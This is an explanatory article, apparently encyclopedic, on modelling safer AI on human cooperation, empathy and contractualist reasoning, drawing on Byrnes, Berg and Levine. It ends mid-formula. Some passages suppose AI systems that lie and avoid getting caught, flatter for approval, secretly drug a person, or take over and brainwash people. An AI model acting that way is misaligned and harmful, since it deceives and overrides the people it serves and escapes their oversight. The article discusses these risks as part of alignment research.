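# Human cooperation, social reasoning and empathy as models for safer AI

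## The proposal and the human abilities it draws on

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. One family of alignment proposals holds that the mental processes behind human prosocial behaviour can guide the design of machines that make safer decisions. Psychologists call behaviour prosocial when it benefits others, often to the disadvantage of the person doing it. Although people pursue their own goals, most also cooperate with strangers, work out what others believe and want, and care to some degree how others fare.

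The proposal addresses the risk that a capable AI system will pursue a goal with no regard for the people in its way. Steven Byrnes (2026) states this problem most starkly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He argues that an AI that can build companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. One way is to search for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome, but nothing in such a search rules out actions that harm people. If the goal is for the human to be happy, a strong enough search may arrive at drugging the human by force. If lying is penalised, the system learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects any superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human ability, to behave like this unless somebody invents a technique that prevents it. He acknowledges that this puts him in the smaller, more pessimistic camp of people who worry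 about AI. He exempts today's chatbots, which he thinks get their abilities mostly from imitating people.

A milder form of the problem does not require superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the objective developers write down imperfectly represents the one they intended.

### How a machine gets its goals

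A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates this number from what happens to the system or what it thinks about. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Anything the rule leaves out, such as whether the opponent enjoyed the game, doesn't affect what the program learns.

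Nobody knows how to write a rule that scores helpfulness, so developers base the score on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and training then favours answers like the ones they ranked highly. The raters only need to recognise helpfulness, not define it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the technique as the foundation of current alignment practice, used at all the leading laboratories.

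### Berg's argument

Why trust the raters? That is roughly where Cameron Berg (2022), in *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, begins. Berg, who studied cognitive science at Yale according to his forum profile, makes three claims and draws a conclusion from them:

1. Many of the most coherent plans for AI safety rely on human judges. In "safety via debate", for example, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one won. Anyone who proposes such a plan presupposes that something about the human mind makes the judge fit for the job.
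2. That something is prosocial or moral thinking. Most people would not want a psychopath in the judge's chair.
3. Cognitive scientists increasingly describe this thinking with computational models, precise enough to make predictions that experiments can test.
4. Researchers should therefore work out which of these mental processes matter most and build a refined version of them into the machine.

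Berg wants to first pull together the best modelling work in social neuroscience, then develop specific proposals for putting the results into AI systems at a competitive cost. He adds that if the plan worked, the human judge might become unnecessary.

The first claim still holds fairly well, since human feedback is now standard, but it no longer covers all training. Bengio and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which no human judges each answer. The reward comes from an objective check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. One could take this as evidence against Berg's premise or as a reason to want his conclusion more, because a system learns nothing about decency from such checks.

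Commenters on the post mostly disputed the second claim. One said that it depends on what the judge has to decide, since a psychopath could rule on whether a plan will produce a diamond in a particular room but should not rule on whether a plan would be good for humanity. Another thought that Berg underrated experience, because a human judge brings decades of negotiating with other people and caring for them, which is very hard to reduce to a simple formula. Berg replied that social experience largely fine-tunes, over a lifetime, core processes that were there from the start. In his post, he notes that young children and even chimpanzees help others without being asked.

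A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that we want people in the loop because they can handle situations nobody foresaw, and that being vaguely prosocial has little to do with it. If that is right, a machine could copy human social instincts faithfully and still lack most of what makes a human judge valuable. Berg's premises do not rule this out. They support the claim that prosocial thinking is necessary in a judge, but he hopes to do without the human judge, which would require prosocial thinking to be nearly sufficient.

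The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "refined". Berg himself suspects that the obvious plan, copying altruism and leaving out envy, is too simple. A machine that can love its neighbour might, for the same reason, be able to hate someone who kills that neighbour.

### Cooperation

Cooperation is easy to explain when people's interests coincide, but harder to explain in social dilemmas, where each person gains by defecting even though all do worse if everyone defects. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) gives the example of picnickers in a public park, who each save some effort by leaving litter behind but together ruin the park.

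Economists study such dilemmas with the public goods game. Each of four players starts with 20 units of money and decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they paid in.

If everybody contributes everything, the pot holds 80 units and grows to 128, and each player ends with 32. Now let one player keep his 20 units while the other three still pay in full. The pot holds 60 and grows to 96, so everyone receives 24. The three contributors end with 24 each, and the free rider has his original 20 as well, which makes 44. The same arithmetic gives the remaining cases:

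| Players who contribute all 20 units | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player $i$ as

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na,$$

where $y$ is the starting sum, $g_i$ is the player's own contribution, $n$ is the number of players and $a$ is what each player gets back per unit in the pot. Here $y = 20$, $n = 4$ and $a = 0.4$. A unit in the pot returns 0.4 to the person who paid it, a loss of 0.6. It also returns 0.4 to each of the other three, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. A player who switches from paying everything to paying nothing is therefore always 12 units better off, whatever the others do. Yet four players who all reason this way end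 with 20 each, when they could have had 32.

Real players start out less selfish than that, but in the last round of Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing and the rest contributed little.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In the classic test, a child watches a character called Sally hide an object and leave the room. Another character, Anne, moves the object while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly that Sally will look in the old hiding place, the child must distinguish Sally's false belief from what the child knows to be true.

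*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022), a review of research on people and machines, describes how theory of mind develops in children. In one experiment, an adult pretended to lose a marker that had rolled off a table, and infants between 12 and 18 months old pointed to it or fetched it. Children begin to grasp false beliefs at about three or four, and the skill becomes stable at five or six. They understand irony and sarcasm later still. Children whose parents often talk about what people think and feel develop theory of mind earlier.

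Theory of mind helps people cooperate by letting them infer what others need and are likely to do, but it doesn't give them a motive to cooperate. A player in the public goods game who cared only about money would still earn 12 units more in a round by keeping everything, even if they knew exactly what the other three were about to contribute. In longer games, such a player might cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, but they would lose that reason once the partner could no longer respond.

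### Empathy and compassion

People use "empathy" to mean several things, and researchers have not agreed on one definition. Designers of machines need separate names for three of these meanings.

Affective empathy means feeling something like what another person feels. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reserves the word "empathy" for this and lists four conditions: a person is in an emotional state; the state resembles someone else's; observing or imagining the other person's state caused it; and the person knows that the other is its source. Without the last condition, the result is emotional contagion, as when a roomful of babies all start crying. An intense response can also blur the distinction between self and other, so that the onlooker feels burdened by the sufferer's pain as if it were their own. Singer calls this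 empathic distress, and it often makes people want to get away.

Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels without having to share it. It amounts to theory of mind about emotions. Good doctors use it to help patients, but good swindlers also use it to deceive people.

Compassion is concern for another's welfare together with a wish to help, whether or not the feeling is shared. Suppose a friend has been humiliated at work but says she is only tired. With affective empathy, you would feel humiliated too. With cognitive empathy, you would recognize that she feels humiliated. With compassion, you would want things to go better for her, and you might feel warmth without feeling humiliated yourself.

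A person can be strong in empathy but weak in theory of mind, or the reverse. Singer's group built a video task that measures both abilities, and the evidence she reviews shows no significant correlation between people's strength in one and their strength in the other. She also reports that psychopathy reduces empathy but leaves theory of mind intact, which fits Berg's use of the psychopathic judge.

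Cognitive and affective empathy can also be separated in simulations. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to keep their own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe a partner's state, which Yoshida and Man treat as cognitive empathy. For others, the partner's distress worsened their own state, a stand-in for affective empathy. Helping emerged only in the second case. The three environments were simple, and linking the agents' states gave them a direct stake in helping, so the result is not very surprising. It does show, on a small scale, that changing the reward can produce helping when adding information does not.

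The payoffs in the public goods game illustrate the same point. Suppose a player values each unit another player earns at $w$ times a unit of his own. Contributing one unit costs him 0.6 and gives 0.4 to each of three others, so the net value to him is $-0.6 + 1.2w$. When $w$ exceeds one half, contributing everything is his best move whatever the others do.

Contributing regardless of what the others do can also leave a player worse off. If the other three keep their money, this player still pays in every round and ends each one with 8 units, while the others each have 28. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports this kind of weakness in simulated agents. Fixed, unconditional concern for a partner made cooperation steadier but left the agents open to exploitation by partners who gave nothing back.

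### What a designer could take from people

One option for AI designers is to treat human cognition as a mechanism to copy. People help one another partly because other people's feelings are rewarding or painful to them, so the designer writes a reward function that works in a similar way. Berg's plan and Byrnes's programme both take this approach, though Byrnes says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that what code to write is an unsolved problem. AE Studio (2023) took the same approach in *The ‘Neglected Approaches’ Approach*, calling it "reverse-engineering prosociality". Its list of topics to study includes empathy, theory of mind and self-other overlap, which is the similarity between a system's internal representations of itself and of others.

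Another option is to treat human cognition as a procedure for machines to imitate. Someone deciding whether to pick a flower in the park may ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do so. A machine could follow the same steps and reach the same conclusion without any feelings about parks or people. The procedure does not guarantee that the machine will act on its conclusion, so the machine's motivation has to come from somewhere else.

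The most modest option is to use human cognition as a source of hypotheses. Findings about people give researchers ideas about what to try in machines and what to look for in them, which they then test on the machines. Berg turns to this use when he considers that his processes might prove impossible to install, since knowing what moves people to communicate honestly could still help researchers notice that a model is deceiving them. This use requires much less evidence than copying a mechanism. A hypothesis only has to be worth testing, while copying requires a correct account of how the mechanism works in people and some assurance that it works the same way in a very different machine.

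Researchers who model safer AI on people disagree about what to copy. Some would give machines social drives like ours. Others would instead copy the way people reason towards terms that everyone concerned could accept. A third group looks beyond the individual mind to norms, reputation and sanctions, which restrain even fairly selfish people. Critics of all three approaches consider human kindness a poor model for a machine, especially one more powerful than the people it deals with.

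## The case for giving machines social drives like ours

Steven Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, and he has spent years looking for a way by studying the human brain. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, machines sufficiently like people can probably do so too, and if people can't, the design of the machines hardly matters. Such machines would need good motives. Most people have at least some, so Byrnes wants to find out where those motives come from and what code could produce similar ones.

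His 2026 design, set out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, uses human social instincts only as a starting point. He does not want to copy people wholesale, because those instincts also produce bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst, and because they operate in creatures that grow up in human bodies, in a human culture, at human speed.

### The machine Byrnes has in mind

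Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes writes about a hypothetical kind, brain-like AGI. He assumes that somebody has worked out how the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, produces intelligence, and has built a machine on the same principles. It would learn by model-based reinforcement learning, meaning it would build a model of the world from experience, use the model to predict where a plan would lead, and favour plans with high predicted reward. Unlike today's language models, it would keep learning for as long as it ran.

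Programmers would still have to write the reward function, and could put anything they liked in it. Byrnes considers this by far their most important opportunity to influence what goals the machine ends up with.

In Byrnes's scenario, the machine also already exists in a laboratory, where it lies and cheats whenever that benefits it. Its makers have noticed but don't know what to do. It needs so little computing power that other groups will have their own within a year or two, perhaps months, and the campaign to stop AI development has already failed. Byrnes expects this situation to end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

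The programme therefore depends on Byrnes's prediction that language models won't scale to general intelligence and that researchers will end up with something closer to the brain. Many researchers disagree, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. They think a large enough language model may not need continuous learning or an explicit model of the world. If they are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety, even according to this essay, which is sympathetic to him.

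### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with more or less random connections and stores everything a person learns. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which change little over a lifetime. It contains the brain's reward function, which has dozens of rules, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

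The Asterisk essayist, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, endorses this division and gives evidence for it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and a general-purpose learner elsewhere. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to loneliness and mating. In songbirds, certain dopamine neurons fire depending on how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, so a learned memory can help determine a reward.

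All this makes the broad division plausible, but it doesn't identify a circuit for compassion in people. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The division also raises the question of how a learned pattern of activity in the cortex reaches the right circuit in the steering part. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter in Byrnes's 2022 series on brain-like AGI, gives the example of feeling stung when your acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. To feel the sting, you need to know who Rita is, how politics works and what people mean when they imply something. You learned all of that, and it exists in your cortex as unlabeled patterns of activity that genes could not have specified in advance. But the sting comes from a fixed circuit in the steering part, which has no concept of Rita or politics. The same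 problem arises with the thought "my friend is sad".

To learn the connection, the brain needs a signal that marks the right answer, and one still has to explain where that signal comes from. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes offered a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It has four steps:

1. The brainstem contains crude detectors for other people. They respond to faces, voices, a human gait or eye contact, much as other innate detectors respond to a skittering spider. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of one's own species.
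2. Small learning circuits, which the Asterisk essay calls Thought Assessors, find out which thoughts tend to accompany a given reaction of the steering part. After that, the thought alone can set off the reaction. This is why you get jittery when somebody tells you there is a spider behind you, and why the flag can come on when you merely think of an absent friend.
3. While the flag is on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The cortex's concepts of feelings are then free to settle on whatever fits the rest of the current thought. If you are thinking about a sad friend, they settle on sadness.
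4. A Thought Assessor that learned its job from your own sadness now responds to your friend's. Because the flag is on, the steering part can treat the signal as somebody else's displeasure and issue a penalty, still without any concept of friends.

Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation", but it involves less than affective empathy as Singer defines it. It is momentary and involuntary, and you needn't end up feeling sad yourself. It doesn't always lead to kindness either, since envy and gloating also depend on registering how someone else feels.

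He is certain of the first two steps, fairly comfortable with the other two, and much less sure of the particular social circuits he builds on them. The animal evidence is ambiguous. He cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He grants that his circuit isn't needed to explain this result, because a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

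### Four rewards from one circuit

The circuit he proposes has a switch. If you regard the other person as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. If you regard them as an enemy, the signs flip. It also matters whether the other person is thinking about you at the time. Byrnes combines the two distinctions in *Social drives 1* (2025) and gets four kinds of reward:

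| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The same circuit accounts for the second column. The detectors for other people respond strongly when someone looks you in the eye or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So the feelings the circuit picks up are largely about you, and you learn to want them to be good.

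Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even though his theory traces both to one circuit. He explains this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn to crave admiration more than to feel compassion. This explanation may be right, but it lets the theory fit almost any mixture of the two traits, so the mixtures people show are weak evidence that the theory is true.

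The strength of the reaction depends on arousal, meaning how much seems to be at stake. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally and still care far more whether your boss is pleased. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have chronically low arousal, which would weaken all four rewards but leave drives such as hunger at full strength.

#### Sympathy Reward

When you believe a friend is suffering, the circuit produces a penalty, which lifts when the friend feels better. After enough repetitions, you want your friends to be happy as an end in itself.

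A belief about a friend is enough to evoke sympathy, even when the friend is out of sight. Byrnes explains why by returning to the spider example. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, you could solve the problem by closing your eyes. But the thought of it is unpleasant too, so you have a reason to deal with the actual spider. Sympathy for a friend can likewise continue after a visit ends.

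But people can also escape the penalty by thinking about something else, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, no longer seeing them as a person, or persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes isn't surprised by this, but he is puzzled that anyone keeps paying attention to a friend in pain. Part of his explanation is that it feels good to be someone whom others would see as compassionate, so the desire for approval helps sustain sympathy.

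#### Approval Reward

*Social drives 2* (2025) starts from the ordinary case in which people find it rewarding when a friend is pleased with them, and so learn to seek credit and avoid blame. At its best, this looks like a desire to help, but it can also lead people to sugar-coat the truth, flatter and jockey for credit.

You can also get a faint version of the reward by imagining how a friend would react if they could see you now. It's immediate and takes no effort, and Byrnes guesses that some people might do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

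The last step is self-image. Thinking about yourself is close to thinking about how others see you, so whether thoughts about yourself feel good or bad depends largely on what the people you admire would make of them. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire readers, she will see the reading as who she really is and blame the walking on restlessness. If they admire walkers, she will do the reverse. Byrnes thinks pride works this way. It leads people to follow norms even when nobody is enforcing them, because breaking them would spoil a self-image they enjoy.

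A commenter on the post doubted that approval could also explain why people punish those who break norms. If nobody had ever seen such punishment, nobody would expect it to win approval, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed that his account needed another stage. In his revised account, people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone then learns that anger is a sign of what a person values, so getting angry at a liar can then show honest friends that you value honesty.

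#### Leaving out the hostile pair

That reply relies on the "enemy" setting, which Byrnes would rather leave out of a machine. The simplest way is to lock the switch at "friend", so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward never arise. He isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

He is more concerned that a machine that had never felt spite might not recognise it in people because, in his account, people register what others feel through their own concepts of those feelings. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, including it only during training, or finding a workaround that isn't based on biology.

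The switch may also be too crude a description of people. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that one can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want his side to lose. Byrnes answered a similar point about "frenemies" by saying that someone can feel like a friend when you attend to one thing about them and like an enemy when you attend to another, and that you can switch rapidly between the two. That would account for the reaction to the soldier, but it would also make the switch depend on what you happen to be attending to, which is less reassuring than if it depended on a fixed fact about whom you like.

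### Why sympathy alone would go wrong

Sympathy Reward teaches an agent to want more pleasure and less displeasure. A powerful AI with no other social motive might drug people by force, as in Byrnes's earlier example, or get rid of them and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Almost nobody wants this future, though Byrnes grants that there are worse ones.

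Byrnes sees a mild form of the same tendency in people. Sympathy gives us some reason to slip a miracle antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink without asking. Most of us wouldn't, and he attributes this to Approval Reward, which makes us care whether the other person would object.

An invented example shows how the second reward can change a decision. An AI looks after a widower who is grieving and has refused medication. It can secretly put an effective drug in his tea, or it can respect his refusal and keep him company. Suppose that the two plans score as follows:

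| Plan | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug his tea | +10 | −9 | +1 |
| Respect his refusal | +4 | +3 | +7 |

On sympathy alone, the AI drugs him, by 10 to 4. With both rewards, it keeps him company, by 7 to 1.

The −9 is the AI's penalty to itself for the reaction it imagines the widower would have if he knew about the drug. He would never find out, so if only his actual reactions counted, the secret drug would carry no penalty and the AI would choose to drug him, by 10 to 7. The decision therefore depends on an imagined reaction, which is why Byrnes emphasises rewards that come from thoughts. Whether such a motive would last in a machine that nobody could catch or punish is a separate dispute.

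Byrnes doesn't see how giving a ruthless machine a useful goal could substitute for giving it virtues. Suppose you ask it for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If its goal is for people to be pleased with the answer today, it will produce a persuasive plan whether or not the plan would work, and experts already disagree about which plans are good. If its goal is for people to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over and brainwash them. He concludes that the machine must care about honesty and helpfulness for their own sake, and the only way he can think of to achieve that is for it to take pride in being honest and helpful.

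### The three ingredients

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* turns this into a design with three ingredients.

The first is a set of concepts for human emotions, with labels that the reward code can read. Byrnes considers three ways to get them. Programmers could copy biology, so that the machine has human-like emotions and learns to recognise them in others. They could show it many videos of people, let it form its own concepts of emotions because these help it predict what people do, and then find those concepts inside the system and label them. Or they could write the concepts by hand. He thinks this last option makes little sense because, although listing emotions is easy, the machine must also connect each one to countless sights, sounds and situations, and it can only do that by learning.

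He leans towards searching and labelling, but has no solution to the dilemma it creates. If the programmers keep correcting the machine with new labels, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, its understanding will keep changing, and the old labels will slowly come to mean something else. All three methods would also benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions, which nobody has.

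The second ingredient is that the machine must use these concepts when it thinks about people. A system could understand grief and still plan a road through a village without the concept becoming active. For this ingredient, Byrnes sees only the biological option. Programmers would install detectors for faces and speech, which ordinary machine learning can already supply, and make it somewhat rewarding for the machine to pay attention to people. He would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, which affects whom the machine comes to care about.

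Finally, those thoughts have to trigger Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Videos could train sympathy but not approval, because nobody in a video is reacting to the machine. Training approval would require live interaction, such as a person setting the machine a problem and saying "great!" when it finds the answer. Programmers could also choose whose approval counts by having software recognise particular faces, which Byrnes observes is a kind of control that parents of teenagers don't have.

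### How a machine might come to value honesty

Approval Reward does not determine what a person is proud of. Some people are proud of their honesty and others of their skateboarding. Byrnes describes two routes by which Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he becomes one. On the "desire-first" route, he starts out loving wine. He gets excited when he meets others who know about it, comes to admire them, and is then proud to be the sort of person they would admire.

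Byrnes distrusts the person-first route, though it seems the obvious one for a machine. On this route, designers choose an honest person, say Hugh, and make the AI want his approval. But the AI observes Hugh's approval whenever he gives it, whether or not the AI has been honest. It is therefore likely to learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest and wins the same approval. The likely result is an ordinary status-seeker that will lie when lying impresses Hugh.

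He prefers the desire-first route, which gives the machine an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. By itself that does nothing for safety, since any capable agent has reason to avoid confusion. But he thinks that, combined with Approval Reward, it can grow into pride in being clear and truthful with other people. He believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way, and he suspects the same of many people who do good work in his field.

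Part of the mechanism is still unclear. *Social drives 2* describes a boy of eight who begs an adult to watch him beat a video-game boss. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care and walks off, and the boy thanks him, beaming. Byrnes first attributed this to the boy's mistaken assumption that other people share his excitement. A clever machine would soon stop making that mistake, and might then lose its urge to share what it had understood. He now suspects the cause is a kind of cross-talk between thoughts. This doesn't involve a false belief, so it could survive in a very intelligent system. He says he is still quite uncertain and that the question seems very important.

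It is, because the preferred route to honesty depends partly on it. The other evidence for that route is mostly one man's introspection. A love of understanding also doesn't obviously make people truthful, since a good poker player wants both to understand the other players and to mislead them.

Byrnes would still have the machine want real people's approval, partly because it needs someone to share its insights with and partly because wanting that approval can bring some respect for fairness. He hopes to get a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people its conclusions whether or not they liked them. He is less keen on an ordinary helpful assistant, because most people don't think it helpful to keep arguing with someone who is badly mistaken, and an assistant that learned helpfulness from them would become a flatterer. He calls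 this his favourite plan, but adds that he hates it, expects it to fail and finds the alternatives worse.

### Would goals crowd out virtues?

Sympathy would give the finished machine goals about the future, while a desire for approval would mostly give it virtues, such as honesty and respect for norms, that apply to what it is doing now. Byrnes worries that the goals would override the virtues in the long run, and he presents both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

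The pessimist imagines an AI that wants a universe full of pleasure and also wants to follow society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but its many small influences on people gradually shift those norms towards accepting that universe. Nobody has to intend this shift, since human culture has already drifted a long way without anyone planning it.

The optimist replies that an AI that cares about respecting people would presumably notice if it were steadily reshaping their values, and object. Culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could look ahead.

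The pessimist finds this inconsistent, because the virtues were meant to be safe by not aiming at outcomes, and now they are expected to protect the distant future. The optimist answers that someone can care about the whole story of their life, including what sort of influence they are on the world, and that treating people well today and leaving them a good future are both part of that story. The pessimist points out that the two will still sometimes conflict. The optimist admits that he can't promise which would prevail, and claims only that the plan might work.

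He then tries a more general argument. An overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward would make the machine force pleasure on everyone, and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which sympathy matters without overriding everything else.

In the widower's case, if the sympathy scores are multiplied by a strength $s$, drugging the tea scores $10s - 9$ and respecting the refusal scores $4s + 3$, so the AI drugs him only if $s$ is greater than 2. A more capable AI might find a plan that would yield 1,000 units of pleasure instead of 10 and incur the same disapproval. It would prefer that plan to respecting the refusal whenever $1000s - 9 > 4s + 3$, which is true when $s$ is above about 0.012. A strength that is safe when the possible pleasure is small may therefore be unsafe when it is large, and the AI has to use the same strength for both.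 Disapproval might grow with the seriousness of the wrong, perhaps fast enough to compensate, but the optimist's argument doesn't show that it would.

Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle. He still thinks it could make the plan fail in practice, and he doesn't know the right balance.

### Nothing to test yet

Byrnes describes no machine built this way, and the kind of AI he has in mind doesn't exist. Among the simulations, Yoshida and Man's comes closest to a test. Its agents helped once a partner's distress worsened their own internal state. That resembles Sympathy Reward, but the programmers fed the partner's state directly to the agent. A real machine would have to work out what people feel and then use that knowledge, which is why Byrnes includes his first two ingredients. The simulation also contained nothing like pride, which his argument mostly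 relies on. Researchers have also trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, but they used a different technique on a different kind of system, so the results can't show whether his would work.

The theory of the human brain is unfinished too. Byrnes says in the comments on *Social drives 2* that, to his knowledge, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on why people like and admire one another, advising readers to skip it because his views had changed so much.

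He plans to study personality research next. People share roughly the same drives, yet some are sincerely honest and others only say what their listeners want to hear. If differences in the strength of a few innate drives could explain this, programmers would have some idea of how strong to make those drives in a machine.

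## The case for copying how people work out fair agreements

The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues propose having a machine copy the steps people go through to find an arrangement that everyone concerned could accept. Developers can try this on existing language models, whereas Byrnes's plan needs a kind of AI that nobody has built and a reward function that nobody knows how to write.

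The proposal comes from a theory of human moral thinking called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if the people it affects could agree to the principles behind it. A resource-rational thinker makes the best use of limited time, information and computing power. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *Resource-rational contractualism*. In their view, the ideal moral judgment is whatever the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. People can rarely do that, so they use shortcuts that usually come close to what they would have agreed.

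### What rational people would agree to

An agreement is mutually beneficial if it leaves each party better off than they would be without it. Usually many agreements meet this condition, and the parties still have to pick one. Levine and colleagues borrow a standard answer from economics. In 1950 John Nash considered the case of two people who can create something of value together, but only if they agree on how to divide it. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

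Suppose Ana and Ben must divide ten chips, each worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten would produce the largest total, $20, but Ana would get nothing and have no reason to agree. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If Ana receives $x$ chips, that product is $x \times 2(10 - x)$, which is largest when $x$ is 5. Ana then gets $5 and Ben gets $10. The total falls to $15, but Levine and colleagues think most people would find this split fairer. They also cite experiments in which people dividing resources settled close to Nash's solution and considered the result fair.

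### Cheaper substitutes for a negotiation

A man runs into a pharmacy because his daughter is having an asthma attack and her inhaler is empty. Six people are waiting. May he go straight to the counter?

He could ask the people in the queue. A real negotiation comes closest to the ideal because they know things he doesn't, such as that one of them is collecting medicine for somebody in worse trouble. But asking takes time, and for many decisions the people affected aren't there to ask.

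He could instead imagine what they would say, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining. He would probably conclude they would let him through. A doctor who operates on an unconscious crash victim relies on similar reasoning, since the law presumes the patient would consent. Virtual bargaining takes less effort than asking, but its accuracy depends on how well the person understands the others.

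Universalization requires less knowledge of the six people. The father asks what would happen if everyone in his position felt free to go to the front. Medical emergencies are rare, so the queue would work much as before, and he may go ahead. A man who is late for his bus may not, because there would be no queue if everyone in a hurry went to the front.

The easiest method is to follow the rule that people wait their turn. It takes almost no thought and works on nearly every visit to a pharmacy, but it gives the wrong answer in this case.

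People can also settle how much each person's welfare counts, then choose whatever gives the best weighted total. They seldom negotiate these weights openly. Levine and colleagues think people negotiate them through emotions such as anger and gratitude. A child who fusses because her sister got more juice may care less about the juice than about what the unequal pouring implies about how much she counts.

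The methods lower in the table involve less negotiating, and those further to the right cover more cases at once.

| | For this case only | For how much each person counts | For all similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | He asks the queue | A health service debates how to weigh patients' needs | Legislators debate a law |
| Imagine negotiating | He imagines their answers (virtual bargaining) | He considers whether they would feel undervalued (implied valuation) | He asks what would happen if everyone did it (universalization) |
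| Reuse an earlier result | He recalls that they let someone through last week (precedent) | He weighs their minutes against his daughter's breathing, using weights people already accept | He waits his turn (rule) |

In this theory, thinking about duties and thinking about outcomes are both shortcuts to the agreement people would have reached by bargaining, though philosophers usually treat the two as rivals. Because the theory combines duties, outcomes and agreement, Levine and colleagues call it a "triple theory", a name they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

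The theory also offers an explanation of why people accept some exceptions to a rule and refuse others. A customer who gets the wrong coffee at a café can go back to the front of the queue, but one who is in a big hurry can't jump it, even though doing so might help them just as much. Levine and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of queues, which is to share out waiting and coffee fairly. The customer with the wrong coffee has already waited. Few people ever hear this purpose stated. They work it out by asking why anyone would have agreed to the rule, much as inverse planning infers a person's goals from their actions.

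### When it pays to think harder

Somebody with all these methods available still has to choose one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice as a formula. An agent picks a method $m$ from its set of methods $M$, and the method leads it to an arrangement $x_m$. The arrangement affects $N$ people, and $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ is what person $i$ gains from it compared with no cooperation at all. Using the method costs $C(m, x_m)$, which covers computing, storing rules and consulting people. The agent should choose the method that achieves

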